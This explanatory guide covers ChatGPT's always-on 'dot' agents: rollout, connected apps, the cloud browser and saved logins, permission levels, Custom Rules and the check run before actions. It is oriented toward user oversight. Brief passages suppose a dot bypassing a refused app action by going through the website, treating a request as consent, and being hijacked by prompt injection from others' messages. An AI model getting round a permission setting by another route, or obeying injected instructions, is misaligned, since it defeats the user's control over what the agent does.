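# ChatGPT dots: setup, app connections, task controls and user oversight

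## What a dot is and how a user sets one up

A dot is a personal agent inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational assistant. An agent is software that receives a goal, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, whereas a plain chatbot only writes a reply. Unlike most agents, a dot keeps working after its user has closed the app, and it may start work that nobody requested. OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026 for subscribers to its more expensive plans, and on December 2 it opened them to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. Users rely on a set of controls, some only days old, to decide what the agent may access, see what it is doing and stop it.

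OpenAI's description of dots has changed a little since the launch. *Introducing dots*, OpenAI's post of September 29, called them "always-on agents built to handle everything". *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, its announcement of December 2, called them "proactive personal assistants", and *Getting started with your dot*, the setup page in its help centre, used similar language on December 4. All three describe the same parts. Each dot has a cloud computer, a virtual machine that OpenAI runs separately from the user's devices. It draws on ChatGPT memory, the information about the user that ChatGPT has kept from earlier conversations. It works through connected apps, which are outside services the user has linked to ChatGPT, such as email or a calendar.

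Users install these apps in packages called plugins, each of which can hold several apps. *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post, says a dot can use over 4,000 apps. On December 4, Сизов (2026) reported more than 10,000 plugins in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*. These figures can't be compared to measure growth because the first counts apps and the second counts plugins.

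### How a dot differs from the rest of ChatGPT

In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, nothing happens until the user types. OpenAI's beginner's guide *Getting started with ChatGPT* (July 2026) recommends Chat mode for quick answers and short drafts, and Work mode for larger jobs that produce something the user can review, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Work mode can run for a long time, but it starts with a request from the user.

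Scheduled tasks come closer to a dot. A scheduled task is an instruction that ChatGPT carries out later, either once or on a timetable. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, since August 25, 2026, Plus and Pro users can also have a task triggered by a new Gmail message, a message in a Slack channel, or a change to a GitHub pull request (a proposed edit to shared code). If the task reaches an action that requires approval, it pauses until the user reviews the action. ChatGPT could therefore run unattended before dots existed, and even users on the free plan can keep three scheduled tasks active.

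A dot receives a goal or a continuing responsibility, such as keeping an eye on household bills, and chooses the steps itself. With a scheduled task, the user writes the instruction in advance and picks the trigger. OpenAI also promises in the December announcement that dots will "find ways to help before you ask", which no scheduled task does.

The closest predecessor to dots is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 and has since withdrawn. Its help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which launched on July 9, 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). The page still includes the old instructions. A user chose agent mode from a menu, or typed a short command, and described one task. The agent worked through it in a virtual browser, paused when it needed clarification or confirmation, and handed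 the browser to the user for logins. On certain sites, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise. Plus subscribers had 40 requests a month and Pro subscribers had 400. A finished task could repeat daily, weekly or monthly, and each repeat counted as a request.

Isa Fulford, who worked on the agent at OpenAI, told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in a 2025 interview that the user initiated every agent task, but that in future an agent should do things without being asked. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI released as a preview the same year, offered suggestions the user had not requested. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* described ChatGPT as moving from answering questions towards being a proactive assistant. Dots combine the agent's ability to act with Pulse's ability to start without a request.

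On its page for the older ChatGPT agent, OpenAI told users to avoid vague, open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." A dot is designed to take on responsibilities of roughly that breadth, often while the user is away. A careful user of ChatGPT agent could reduce the risk by writing a narrow request and watching the result, but a dot's user has to set most of the limits in the settings.

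### From launch to ChatGPT Plus

OpenAI presented dots at DevDay, its annual developer conference. According to that day's entry in the *ChatGPT release notes*, dots run on GPT-6 Astra and were available only to Pro and Business Premium users aged 18 or older in supported markets. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Enterprise customers could try a beta version, which was off by default. For the first month, OpenAI did not count dot use against plan allowances.

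Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports two reasons Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave for starting with a limited release: dots need a great deal of computing power, and a small rollout would help both the company and its users learn how people use them. Some Plus subscribers took part in a test in November. On November 18 OpenAI switched dots on by default in eligible Enterprise workspaces, though administrators could opt out. On December 2 dots opened to Plus subscribers generally, and to the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, told Ortiz that more efficient models had made this wider release possible. His explanation addresses the demand for computing power but covers little of what OpenAI learned from two months of use.

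It is unclear whether dots still run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI brings new models into ChatGPT every few weeks; it added GPT-6.1 Sol to Work and Codex, its coding agent, on the day dots came out, and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the December rollout without naming a model. The launch entry is therefore firm evidence only for September, and a user reading an October test of dots cannot assume that they run on the same model in December.

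### Who can have one

The table shows the situation in early December 2026. It is based on OpenAI's setup page as of December 4 and on the news site Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026), an account of OpenAI's pages from the day before.

| Plan | Dot included | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | OpenAI has no timetable for free users |
| Plus ($20 a month) | Yes, in a gradual rollout | Age 18 or over; supported regions; a daily limit on work |
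| Pro (from $100 a month) | Yes | Age 18 or over; supported regions; more work than on Plus |
| Business Standard | Yes | One personal dot per member; usage limits; eligible workspaces |
| Business Premium | Yes | Eligible workspaces |
| Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | On by default since November 18 | One personal dot per member; administrators can opt out; not in workspaces that keep data or run models in the United Arab Emirates |

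OpenAI is inconsistent about where dots are available. In its December announcement, it says it is bringing dots to Plus "worldwide" and calls them available "globally", but its setup page limits dots on the same plans to "supported regions", which include the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. Thesis9 found no complete list of these regions by country and no date by which every eligible Plus account will have a dot. The setup page is the safer guide because it sets out eligibility. A Plus subscriber who sees no dot may live outside a supported region or may still be waiting for the rollout, and OpenAI has published little that would help them tell which.

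The Plus plan limits how much work a dot can do in a day. OpenAI has temporarily raised the limit and, as Thesis9 reports, has warned that it may fall again. The permanent figure is unknown. A user who reaches the limit can still talk to the dot, but the dot cannot start new tasks in other threads until the limit resets. Any work it starts in ChatGPT Work or Codex also counts towards the Plus allowance for those tools. The cap is meant to ration computing power, but it also limits what a misdirected dot can start in one day.

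Enterprise teams pay nothing extra until billing begins on January 14, 2027. A Pro subscriber who downgrades to Plus keeps the dot, with Plus limits, if dots are available on that account. Otherwise, the dot pauses.

According to the setup page, each member of an Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspace and each holder of a Business Standard seat can have one personal dot. For Plus and Pro, OpenAI refers to "your dot" in the singular. This may change, as Bonifacic (2026) wrote on launch day in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users would soon be able to control several.

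### Setting up a dot

OpenAI recommends that users sign in to the right account and begin on the dots page of the ChatGPT website in a desktop browser. According to Thesis9's December 3 report, users can also begin in the ChatGPT desktop app, including the Windows version, or in the latest iOS and Android apps, where dots have their own tab or a sidebar entry. The ChatGPT website does not support dots in phone browsers. At launch, users could create a dot only on a desktop, so guides from the first weeks may be out of date on this point.

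When Plus subscribers can't find their dot, the most common reason is probably that they are in the wrong workspace. Someone who uses ChatGPT both privately and at work may have two workspaces, and the Plus dot appears only in the personal one. The dot may also be missing if the app is out of date. OpenAI asks users to contact support if a dot has disappeared, they see an error, or they believe they should already have access.

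The user can name the dot. In *OpenAI's Dots*, a first-hand account from launch week, Voorhees called his Puck, after the sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, and used it more and more over the following days. OpenAI's artwork shows dots as fuzzy, brightly coloured creatures. A name and a pet-like appearance can encourage users to trust a dot and forget that it is a language model with a computer.

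According to the setup page, a new dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory and adapts to how the user likes to work. Сизов reports that this context also includes earlier Codex conversations. Keverenge considers it the main advantage over rivals such as Meta's Muse, which is free and can also watch eBay listings and flag missed emails, because people who already do much of their work in ChatGPT don't need to brief a separate app. However, the dot may also start with years of remarks about health, money or colleagues. Users who would not want an assistant to act on an old remark have reason to review ChatGPT's saved memories before creating the dot, especially since it can also use this context in work it starts unasked.

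Digital Matters' *How to Set Up a ChatGPT Dot* (2026), a guide from October 21, lists the remaining steps as connecting apps, setting Custom Rules, and then giving the dot a safe first task. Custom Rules is OpenAI's name for the user's instructions on what a dot may do alone and what needs approval. The apps available in December include email and calendar accounts from Google, Microsoft and iCloud, Google Drive for files, and plugins such as Health and Finances. A careful user might set the rules before connecting apps, since a dot that has access to an inbox but no rules yet follows OpenAI's defaults.

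OpenAI's setup page offers work-related examples of a first goal, such as a presentation that the dot updates as new information comes in, show notes and social posts based on an interview transcript, or an app change that the dot writes and tests. The December announcement has more domestic examples, including an unexpected rise in an internet bill and a clash of shifts at a volunteer event. An apartment search is a better first task than rearranging volunteers' shifts. It needs a budget, a list of requirements and the public web, and if the dot makes a mistake, the user loses a little time reading unsuitable listings. Rearranging shifts involves other people, who may have changed their plans by the time anyone notices a mistake.

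### How to reach it

A user can write to a dot or call it in ChatGPT, message it in Slack, or call it from a car through Apple CarPlay. Thesis9 and oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese news item of the same day, give the same list for December. The launch post also named Microsoft Teams and text messages, but the current status of both is more complicated.

Neither December report mentions Teams as a way to reach a personal dot, so a Plus subscriber cannot assume it is available. Texting began on October 28, a month after the launch post advertised it, as a beta for Pro users in the United States. By December it had extended to some Pro users in Canada and Mexico, but Plus, Business and Enterprise users still do not have it. To set it up, the user opens the dot's profile and selects Texting. It requires iMessage on an iPhone or RCS, the successor to SMS, on an Android phone. The text conversation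 shares its memory and plugins with the one in ChatGPT, and the dot also sends messages unprompted when it has an update. According to OpenAI's release notes, the dot can exchange texts only with its user, and the messages pass through Linq, an outside messaging company. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses soon, so that a user can copy one in on a thread about a meeting. Email would be a larger step than the other channels because people besides the user could then write to the dot.

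### What it can do with nothing connected

Before the user links any apps, a dot already has its cloud computer and whatever is in ChatGPT memory. With these, it can do research on the public web, write and revise documents, build and test software, and watch public pages such as property listings or shop prices. It cannot see the user's inbox, calendar or stored files, or send email from the user's account. It needs the user's consent before it can fill in a saved password on a website, and it cannot access the user's own computer unless the user sets up a separate link to it. If a person has been linking apps to ChatGPT for some time, their dot may start with more access than this, so they should check on the first day which plugins it may use.

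The user must grant anything beyond this minimum. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), published on launch day, says that users give dots goals and define what they can do on their own. Access, permission, approval and initiative are easy to confuse. Access covers the apps, websites, files and computers the dot can reach. Permission is a standing setting that determines which actions the dot may take without asking. Approval is the user's consent to one proposed action, given when the dot asks for it. Initiative is work the dot starts without a request.

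An example from the December announcement contains all four. A television that the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The dot notices, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot needs access to the user's inbox to find the purchase. It has permission to look up the policy without asking, but it needs the user's approval to start the refund request. If the user never mentioned television prices, the dot began the errand on its own initiative. Because these are separate, a user can connect an entire inbox and still insist on seeing every message before it goes out.

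## What a dot can reach: apps, websites and the user's own computer

A user grants a dot access to apps, websites and computers separately. Each has its own settings, so removing one kind of access doesn't remove the others. If a user disconnects Gmail in ChatGPT's plugin settings, the dot may still be signed in to the Gmail website through its browser.

A dot can't do anything beyond its access, whatever permissions the user has chosen. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, as of October 23, what an app can do depends on its features, what the user granted when connecting it, and any limits a workspace administrator has set.

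If the connection to an email account only allows reading, the dot can't send anything, even with the loosest permission. Todoist, the maker of a to-do list app, also distinguishes access from permission in an August help page. It explains that the prompts asking users to approve changes come from ChatGPT and that Todoist has no setting that controls them.

Users can also have ChatGPT ask before it reads anything. One click still grants access, though, and the request tends to come when the user wants a job finished and may approve it too readily. Someone who never wants a dot to read their medical letters would do better to keep them out of every account it can reach.

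### Connecting an app

To connect an app on a computer, the user opens Settings, then Plugins, and picks the app or the plugin that contains it. Selecting "Install plugin" may start the connection immediately; otherwise the user selects "Connect". The user then usually signs in with the company that provides the outside service and reviews what ChatGPT is requesting. Digital Matters reported in October that on a phone, the same list is in the dot's profile under Customize, then Plugins.

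Installing a plugin and connecting an account are separate steps. Some plugins contain only skills, which are packaged instructions for a type of work, and don't reach any outside service. Some apps need no individual sign-in, and others use a connection that an administrator manages. The number of plugins is therefore a poor guide to how much a dot can see, and the connected accounts are a better one.

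During sign-in, the provider may also ask the user to approve permissions, which set the limits of what ChatGPT can read or change in the account. If the provider allows the user to decline a permission and the user does so, the dot cannot do what that permission covers through the app, whatever the user later chooses in ChatGPT.

Through a connected app, a dot can also open only what the connected account can open. OpenAI tells users to sign in with an account that already has access to the information they need. If the dot needs only one shared folder, the user can limit its access by sharing that folder with a secondary account and connecting that account instead of their main one.

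Some apps accept several accounts at once, such as a private and a work mailbox, and the user can review each one under Settings > Plugins. When a dot can't find a document that the user knows exists, OpenAI advises checking the selected account, the provider's authorisation and any workspace restrictions.

In launch week, Voorhees found that his dot could use the plugins he had connected to ChatGPT before creating it, but only after he allowed it to. It asked for permission to use each one when a task first needed it, and he thought the requests were well paced and not annoying. One drawback is that the user never decides on the whole set at once. After a few weeks of reasonable requests, a dot may have access to the inbox, calendar, file store and family finances, so it makes sense to review the full list now and then.

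Employers can add their own limits. In ChatGPT Business, many apps are available by default, while new Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set. An Enterprise customer can also ask OpenAI to stop people from connecting accounts on the company's email domain to a personal ChatGPT workspace, which could prevent someone with a private Plus dot from letting it read their work email. However, the restriction covers only certain apps and does not remove existing connections, so an employee who linked a work account earlier may still be connected.

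### What passes between ChatGPT and an app

Many connections only fetch information when ChatGPT requests it, but some apps can also send updates. The user describes the activity to follow, such as new messages in a Slack channel, and what ChatGPT should do with it. Matching messages then arrive in the conversation, but only if the connected account is allowed to see them. OpenAI describes this feature for ChatGPT conversations in general, without naming dots or listing the apps that support it. If an always-on agent received such updates, other people's messages could trigger it to act, which is one reason prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent) is a concern.

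ChatGPT also sends information to apps. If a user asks the design service Canva for a flyer and has Memory turned on, Canva may receive relevant details from ChatGPT's memories, such as that the user runs a dog-walking business. Apps may also see the user's IP address, device type, language settings and approximate location. Each app's own terms and privacy policy govern how it handles this data.

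ChatGPT can also use what it finds in an app to write web searches. This is often helpful, as when a dot reads a receipt and then searches for the exact model of television. But a detail from a private email can also end up in a search query, even if the dot has no permission to send email. Users who think it is harmless to let a dot read their apps may overlook this.

### Disconnecting an app

To remove an app's access, the user opens Settings, then Plugins, selects the app and disconnects it. Tightening the app's permission makes ChatGPT ask more often but leaves the app connected, and the user can loosen the permission again at any time.

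Providers may have their own disconnect option. Todoist's instructions for repairing a faulty connection list removing the plugin in ChatGPT and revoking access in Todoist as separate steps. A user who wants to disconnect fully should do both. The provider's option is also useful to someone who has lost access to their ChatGPT account, because it does not depend on OpenAI's settings.

### The cloud browser

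A dot reaches websites through its cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's machines. The dot can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, and it can continue after the user switches off their computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as it stood on November 28, describes the browser as part of ChatGPT Work. The security news site Xcelcor checked OpenAI's help pages on December 3, and its article *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) directs dot users to the same settings.

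The cloud browser shares nothing with the browser on the user's device, so it cannot access its open tabs, browsing history, saved passwords, cookies or extensions. A user who has signed in to a shop on their laptop must sign in again before a dot can see their orders there.

Under Settings, then Cloud browser, the user picks one of three rules for new websites:

- **Always ask**, the default, pauses for the user's consent before the browser opens a site for the first time.
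- **Auto approve** lets ChatGPT check the address and pause only if it seems unsafe.
- **Always allow** opens every site. OpenAI advises against it.

The user can also allow or block individual sites, and these choices override the general rule. If the user blocks their bank's website, it stays blocked even if they later switch to a looser setting. Allowing a site does not approve the dot's actions there, and OpenAI says ChatGPT will still ask before making a booking or a payment.

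"Always ask" works better when the user is at the screen than when a dot is working alone. A dot that watches for apartments on a dozen property sites may stop at each new site until its user returns. "Auto approve" avoids most of these pauses, but checking a site's address can only reveal a fake copy of a well-known site, not harmful content that strangers have posted on the real one. For a task like the apartment search, a user can keep the default and allow the main property sites in advance.

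Some websites block automated browsers, so the dot may be unable to open a page that loads normally on the user's laptop. If the dot gets stuck for another reason, the user can take over the cloud browser from a phone or computer and finish the step.

OpenAI recommends using a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the job. One advantage is that an app offers a defined set of actions, while a signed-in website offers nearly everything the account holder can do there. For example, a delivery app might only let ChatGPT track parcels, while the company's website may also let a signed-in visitor change the delivery address.

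### Signing in with a saved password

The cloud browser's access to private accounts grew quickly in 2026. On July 22, OpenAI told users that the browser could not sign in to websites. OpenAI added sign-ins to ChatGPT Work on August 25. Since December 2, a dot has been able to use the user's saved logins, with the user's approval.

If there is no saved login, ChatGPT pauses when the browser reaches a supported sign-in page and shows the user a secure form. Before the form appears, a separate AI model checks the request and the destination of the login details for signs of phishing. The user can see the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page. The username and password then go straight to the cloud browser. OpenAI says the model never sees them and ChatGPT does not store them. The user may also have to enter a security code.

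The December feature saves the user from typing a login. According to Xcelcor's account of OpenAI's release notes, the login can come from ChatGPT Password Manager, a connected vault in 1Password (a separate password service), or the password manager on an iPhone or Android phone. Ortiz also reports the first two sources. With 1Password, the user picks the saved login, checks the website address and approves it. OpenAI says the AI model does not see the password.

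None of this protects a password that the user pastes into the chat or leaves in a document the dot can read. The assurance about 1Password may not apply to ChatGPT Password Manager. OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT does not store credentials concerns the sign-in form, but a password manager has to store passwords. Xcelcor found no help page for ChatGPT Password Manager, so it could not explain how to remove a login saved there. It also found no instructions for using the phone password managers and no list of websites that support any of these sign-ins. Until OpenAI publishes more, 1Password is easier to check.

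After a user approves a login once, the dot can return to that account without the password or a new approval for as long as the site keeps it signed in. When a site accepts a password, it gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the visitor. The browser sends the cookie back with each request, and the site treats the visitor as signed in until the session expires, which may take minutes at a bank or months at a shop.

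Hiding the password from the model stops it from repeating the password in a message or trying it on another site, but does not limit what a dot can view once it is signed in. Any limits on the dot's actions come from the permission settings and OpenAI's own rules. A user who approves a login for one errand, such as comparing electricity tariffs, has in practice given the dot access to that account for later errands too.

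To sign the dot out, the user opens Settings, then Cloud browser, and selects Cookies under Browser data. They can clear the data for one site or for all of them. The technology site Notebookcheck pointed out in August that signing out on the website itself won't sign the dot out, because the dot's session is in the cloud browser. The user removes 1Password separately, under Settings, then Passwords. This should prevent new logins from the vault, but sessions already open are likely to continue until they expire or the user clears the cookies.

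### The dot's computer and the user's own

Voorhees identified his dot's cloud computer as a virtual Linux machine. If a dot deletes the wrong folder there, the originals on the user's own machine are safe.

In the first days after launch, Voorhees linked his Mac by clicking on his dot and granting it access. The dot could then use the Mac's files and apps alongside its cloud computer, though the ChatGPT app had to stay open on the Mac. So a dot can keep researching in the cloud while the user's laptop is closed, but it can't fetch a file from that laptop.

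Voorhees could connect only one Mac at a time, and he had to grant access from that Mac. He works on a Mac Studio at his desk and has two Mac minis that run scripts. When he was out with his laptop and wanted the dot to update a script on one of the minis, he had to connect to the mini remotely, authorise the dot there and switch back to the laptop. On a poor Wi-Fi connection, that might not work at all. He would prefer the approach of Meta's Muse, which can join a user's private network through a service called Tailscale.

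These limits have a security benefit that Voorhees does not discuss. If access has to start on the computer itself, a thief with the user's unlocked phone can't simply give the dot access to the user's home computer. Restricting the dot to one Mac also limits the damage from a single mistake. The limits are a nuisance for someone who manages several machines, but most Plus subscribers will probably never notice them.

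It is unclear whether either limit still applies. Voorhees published his test on October 2, and OpenAI has changed dots repeatedly since. Ortiz and Xcelcor both describe the December 2 changes, but neither mentions connected computers. Users with more than one Mac would need to check in the ChatGPT app.

Support for Windows is also uncertain. Digital Matters reported in October that users connect a computer from the desktop app, which also has a Windows version. It did not report that a dot can operate a Windows PC, and Voorhees tested only Macs. Windows users should therefore choose a dot for this purpose only if they can see the option in their own app. The ChatGPT app runs on Intel and newer Macs with macOS 14 or later, according to Giret (2026), in *ChatGPT App is Now Available on Intel-Based Macs*, but this does not prove that a dot can work on every such machine.

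A connected Mac can expose much more than a connected app. It may hold years of documents, messages and photographs, and its browser is probably signed in to many accounts. Digital Matters, citing OpenAI's setup guide, reports that a dot cannot use the user's browser sign-ins because its cloud browser keeps separate sessions. That separation may not apply when a dot works on the Mac itself.

OpenAI's desktop software complicates the question because it offers two more ways to browse. OpenAI said in July that the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own data, while a Chrome extension for Codex can use the person's existing Chrome profile, including open tabs and signed-in accounts. It is unclear whether a dot on a connected Mac can use that extension, so it is safer for anyone who has installed it to assume that a dot may be able to. Digital Matters' advice to leave one's own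 computer disconnected at first is sensible, and many household tasks never need access to it.

### When the dot has already copied the data

Suppose a user connects Google Drive and asks a dot to compare two rental contracts. The dot saves both contracts on its cloud computer, writes a summary, and remembers the rent and notice period. A week later, the user disconnects Google Drive.

The dot can no longer open Google Drive through the app, but it may still have the contracts. In its article on connected apps, OpenAI describes disconnecting as a way to remove the app's access and does not mention copies ChatGPT has already made. OpenAI also says there that ChatGPT may remember relevant information from an app if Memory is on, unless the app or source prevents this. Xcelcor reports that users cannot currently view or delete individual dot memories.

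Copies can exist elsewhere too. The summary may be in another connected app, or the dot may have emailed it to someone. In workplaces, some administrator-managed apps can copy and index content in advance so that ChatGPT answers faster, as OpenAI noted in an October 12 version of the same article. That index may include documents the user never asked about.

Disconnecting only blocks future access to the source. It stops the dot from reading next month's contracts, but the dot may still have access to this month's. The table shows the limits of each step, based on OpenAI's pages from October and November, Voorhees's October test and Xcelcor's December report.

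| Step | What it should stop | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the app's permission | Reading or acting without asking | The dot's access to the app |
| Disconnect the app in ChatGPT | New reading and actions through the app | Copied files, memories, and the authorisation at the provider |
| Revoke access at the provider | Any further use of that authorisation | Copied files and memories |
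| Clear a website's cookies | The dot's open session on that site | The saved login, which the user can approve again |
| Disconnect 1Password | New logins from the vault | Sessions that are already open |
| Close the ChatGPT app on the Mac | Work on that Mac | Files the dot has copied to its cloud computer |
| Turn off Memory in ChatGPT | Sharing of memories between ChatGPT and the dot | Memories the dot already has |

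A user can ask the dot to delete its copies, and this may well work for files. It is harder to confirm that nothing remains in a draft, a summary or a memory. The user can protect their data more reliably beforehand by choosing which account to connect and what that account can open.

### Use of the data for training

The "Improve the model for everyone" setting, under Settings, then Data Controls, separately determines whether OpenAI may train its models on this material. On personal plans, including Plus and Pro, OpenAI may train on information from connected apps when the setting is on. According to Xcelcor's December report, the setting on these plans also covers the actions a dot takes. For Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, OpenAI does not train on app information by default.

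The user's data controls also apply to information from websites, but OpenAI said in August that it never trains on login details people enter for the cloud browser. Its statements do not specifically cover files on a connected Mac, so users who don't want those files in training data should turn the setting off before connecting the computer.

The training setting also affects the relatives, clients and doctors whose messages are in a user's inbox, and they have no say in it. Someone who has never minded OpenAI training on their own chats may want to reconsider before connecting their inbox. Changing an app's permission to "Always ask" does not change the training setting, which OpenAI treats as a separate control.

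## When a dot may act without asking

When a dot proposes an action in an account it can reach, the action may go ahead, wait for the user's approval, or not happen. Permission determines which of these happens in advance for a whole class of actions, while approval applies to a single action. For instance, a user can approve one email to a plumber without giving the dot permission to email anyone it chooses.

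The company behind an app, an employer's administrator and OpenAI can each block an action that the user would have allowed. OpenAI's most detailed explanation of these settings covers connected apps and predates dots.

### Permission levels for connected apps

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, in a version from about September 1, 2026, describes four levels:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads anything in the app or changes anything there.
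- **Allow read actions:** ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before it makes a change.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** ChatGPT carries out low-risk actions by itself. When an action carries a higher risk, ChatGPT may ask the user or refuse.
- **Allow all actions:** ChatGPT carries out any action the app supports without asking again. OpenAI warns that this level carries elevated risk.

The user sets a general permission level under Settings > Plugins > Permissions. This menu may not appear until they have installed a plugin that includes an app. The highest general level is normally "Allow low-risk actions", so a user usually can't allow all actions in every app with one setting. "Allow all actions" may be available for an individual app or account.

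A level set for one account applies only to that account. Someone with two mailboxes could choose "Allow read actions" for the one that receives newsletters and "Always ask" for the one that receives medical letters. Selecting "Default" or "Reset" returns an account to the general level.

"Allow read actions" suits most of the first jobs a user gives a dot. A dot with this permission can look through a year of internet bills and report that the price has gone up, but it has to ask before it writes to the provider.

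### What counts as higher risk

OpenAI says an action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information, or be difficult to undo. Its examples are:

- contacting other people, whether by email, chat, comment or invitation
- making a new file or record, or altering or removing an existing one
- adjusting the settings that control an account, its security or who can see its contents
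- buying something or moving money in another way
- giving out private details, such as those about a person's health, finances or identity

This covers nearly every change an assistant might make in an app. If creating a file can count as higher risk, it is hard to know which changes are low-risk, and OpenAI gives no examples. Labeling an email and ticking off a to-do item both seem harmless, but ticking off the item also edits a record. A user who chooses "Allow low-risk actions" therefore lets OpenAI decide which actions qualify. "Allow read actions" is much clearer, because reading and changing are easier to tell apart.

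ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without asking the user to approve it. In an ordinary conversation, the user would probably notice and do the job themselves. A dot working overnight may instead leave the job unfinished or try another way.

The other way could be through a website such as Gmail's. The level set for the app doesn't apply there, and only the cloud browser's settings and OpenAI's safeguards do.

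### Approval cards

When an app action needs approval, ChatGPT may show a card that describes the app and the proposed action. "Deny" or "Decline" stops the action, and "Allow" or "Allow once" approves it this time only.

The card may also offer two broader choices. "Allow low-risk actions" approves the current action and lets ChatGPT take future low-risk actions with the same account. "Always allow" lets ChatGPT take any supported action with that account without asking again. A user who selects "Always allow" for a dentist's appointment also agrees to future changes to that calendar that they haven't seen.

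Choosing "Allow once" is the better habit. A user who tires of the requests can change the level later in the settings, when they are thinking about the whole account rather than a single task.

OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces, for connections that ChatGPT makes available automatically, or for actions that need additional safety review. It also advises users to check which account an action will use. Even a polite reply to a client may be awkward if it comes from a private address instead of a work one.

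### Whether the app levels apply to dots

They probably do, but OpenAI wrote its page on app permissions before it launched dots, and the page does not mention them.

Dots use the same plugins and connected accounts as the rest of ChatGPT. In launch week, Voorhees's dot asked before using each of his plugins for the first time, as an app set to "Always ask" might. Todoist explained in August that approval prompts come from ChatGPT, not the app, which also suggests a shared system.

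However, OpenAI has built separate safety settings for at least one other kind of agent, the workspace agent, which an author sets up for use in an organisation. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, any action that writes or changes something needs human approval by default, although the author can alter this. Custom Rules may be part of a similar separate system for dots. Voorhees's experience fits either possibility.

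A user can test this safely by setting their email app to "Allow read actions", asking the dot to send a message to their own address, and seeing whether a card appears. They can then repeat the test with a looser level. If the result is the same, the dot may be following other rules or treating the request itself as consent.

### Custom Rules

OpenAI's safety post of September 29 presented Custom Rules as a way for users to set their preferences. A rule can cover details that the app levels don't, such as a person, a price or a kind of commitment. For example, a rule can treat an email to the user's sister differently from an email to their employer, while "Allow read actions" treats both the same.

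In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* (December 4, 2026), Amanda Caswell contrasts an assistant that finds a better deal on an internet bill with one that signs its user up with a new provider. OpenAI's safeguards for payments might not catch the sign-up, because a new broadband contract may cost nothing on the day. A user could cover this and similar cases with rules such as:

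- "Compare internet deals whenever you like. Ask me before you start, change or cancel a contract, even if there is nothing to pay today."
- "You may accept calendar invitations from my sister. Show me all other invitations first."
- "Draft replies to my landlord, but never send them."
- "If you aren't sure whether a rule applies, ask me."

A useful rule specifies an action and what the dot should do about it. "Be careful with money" leaves the dot to decide what careful means. "Ask before any purchase over $20" is clearer, but a dot could reasonably take it as permission to make purchases of $20 or less without asking.

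A Custom Rule can't give a dot access that an app's provider has refused. It also shouldn't lift an employer's restrictions or let the dot take an action that OpenAI leaves to the user. Someone who writes "You may transfer up to $50 to my daughter" should still expect to make the transfer themselves.

Rules are also harder to enforce than app levels. Software can apply "Allow read actions" by checking the type of action, since sending an email is not reading. The rule about the landlord requires the dot to recognize that a message from a letting agency concerns the landlord. It will probably get this right most of the time, but if an action must never happen, the user should remove the access that makes it possible and keep Custom Rules for finer distinctions.

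A rule can conflict with an app's level. For example, a user might set Gmail to "Always ask" but also write a rule that lets the dot answer their sister. It isn't clear which would take priority, so a user who wants the stricter result is safer choosing it in both places.

### The check before a dot acts

In its safety post, OpenAI also promises "a separate check before dots act". A dot that has misread an email may rely on the same misreading when it checks its own reply, so a separate review has a better chance of catching the mistake. Because the review comes first, it can also keep the reply from going out, whereas a record of past actions can only help the user deal with the mistake afterwards.

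How much the check catches depends on what it examines. If a dot is about to send a message to a shop, a reviewer could spot a stray card number from the draft alone. But the reviewer would also need the user's instructions to see that the user had told the dot not to contact this shop.

Around September 1, OpenAI said it evaluates actions in connected apps against the app's capabilities, the provider's permissions, workspace policies and its own safety protections. That list doesn't include the user's intentions, but the check for dots came later and may cover more factors.

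It is also unclear how often the check runs. "Before dots act" could mean before every click, or only before steps that affect someone or something outside the dot's cloud computer. Checking every click would be slower, but it might detect a problem while the dot was still filling in a form.

To judge the check, users would need to know how often it lets a harmful action through and how often it stops a harmless one. Xcelcor's December 3 account of OpenAI's help pages gives neither figure. Without them, the check is a poor reason for users to loosen their settings, though it is a welcome addition to those settings.

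### Actions that need the user

The user must perform some actions personally, whatever permissions the dot has. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that the user has to take over for the most sensitive ones, "like changing a password or transferring money". OpenAI says it designed the dot to ask before making payments or bookings.

The dot finds a table and reserves it after the user agrees, but the user must complete a money transfer themselves. This is safer than approving a transfer for the dot to make, because the user sees the recipient and amount on the bank's own page instead of relying on the dot's summary. Users also change passwords themselves, which prevents a confused or hijacked dot from locking them out of an account.

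OpenAI's wording leaves some cases unclear. "Like" introduces examples, so a dot may have to hand over other actions to the user too. Paying rent by bank transfer could count as a payment, which the dot may make after asking, or as a transfer, which it may not make at all. A user who wants to make every bank payment themselves can write a Custom Rule that says so.

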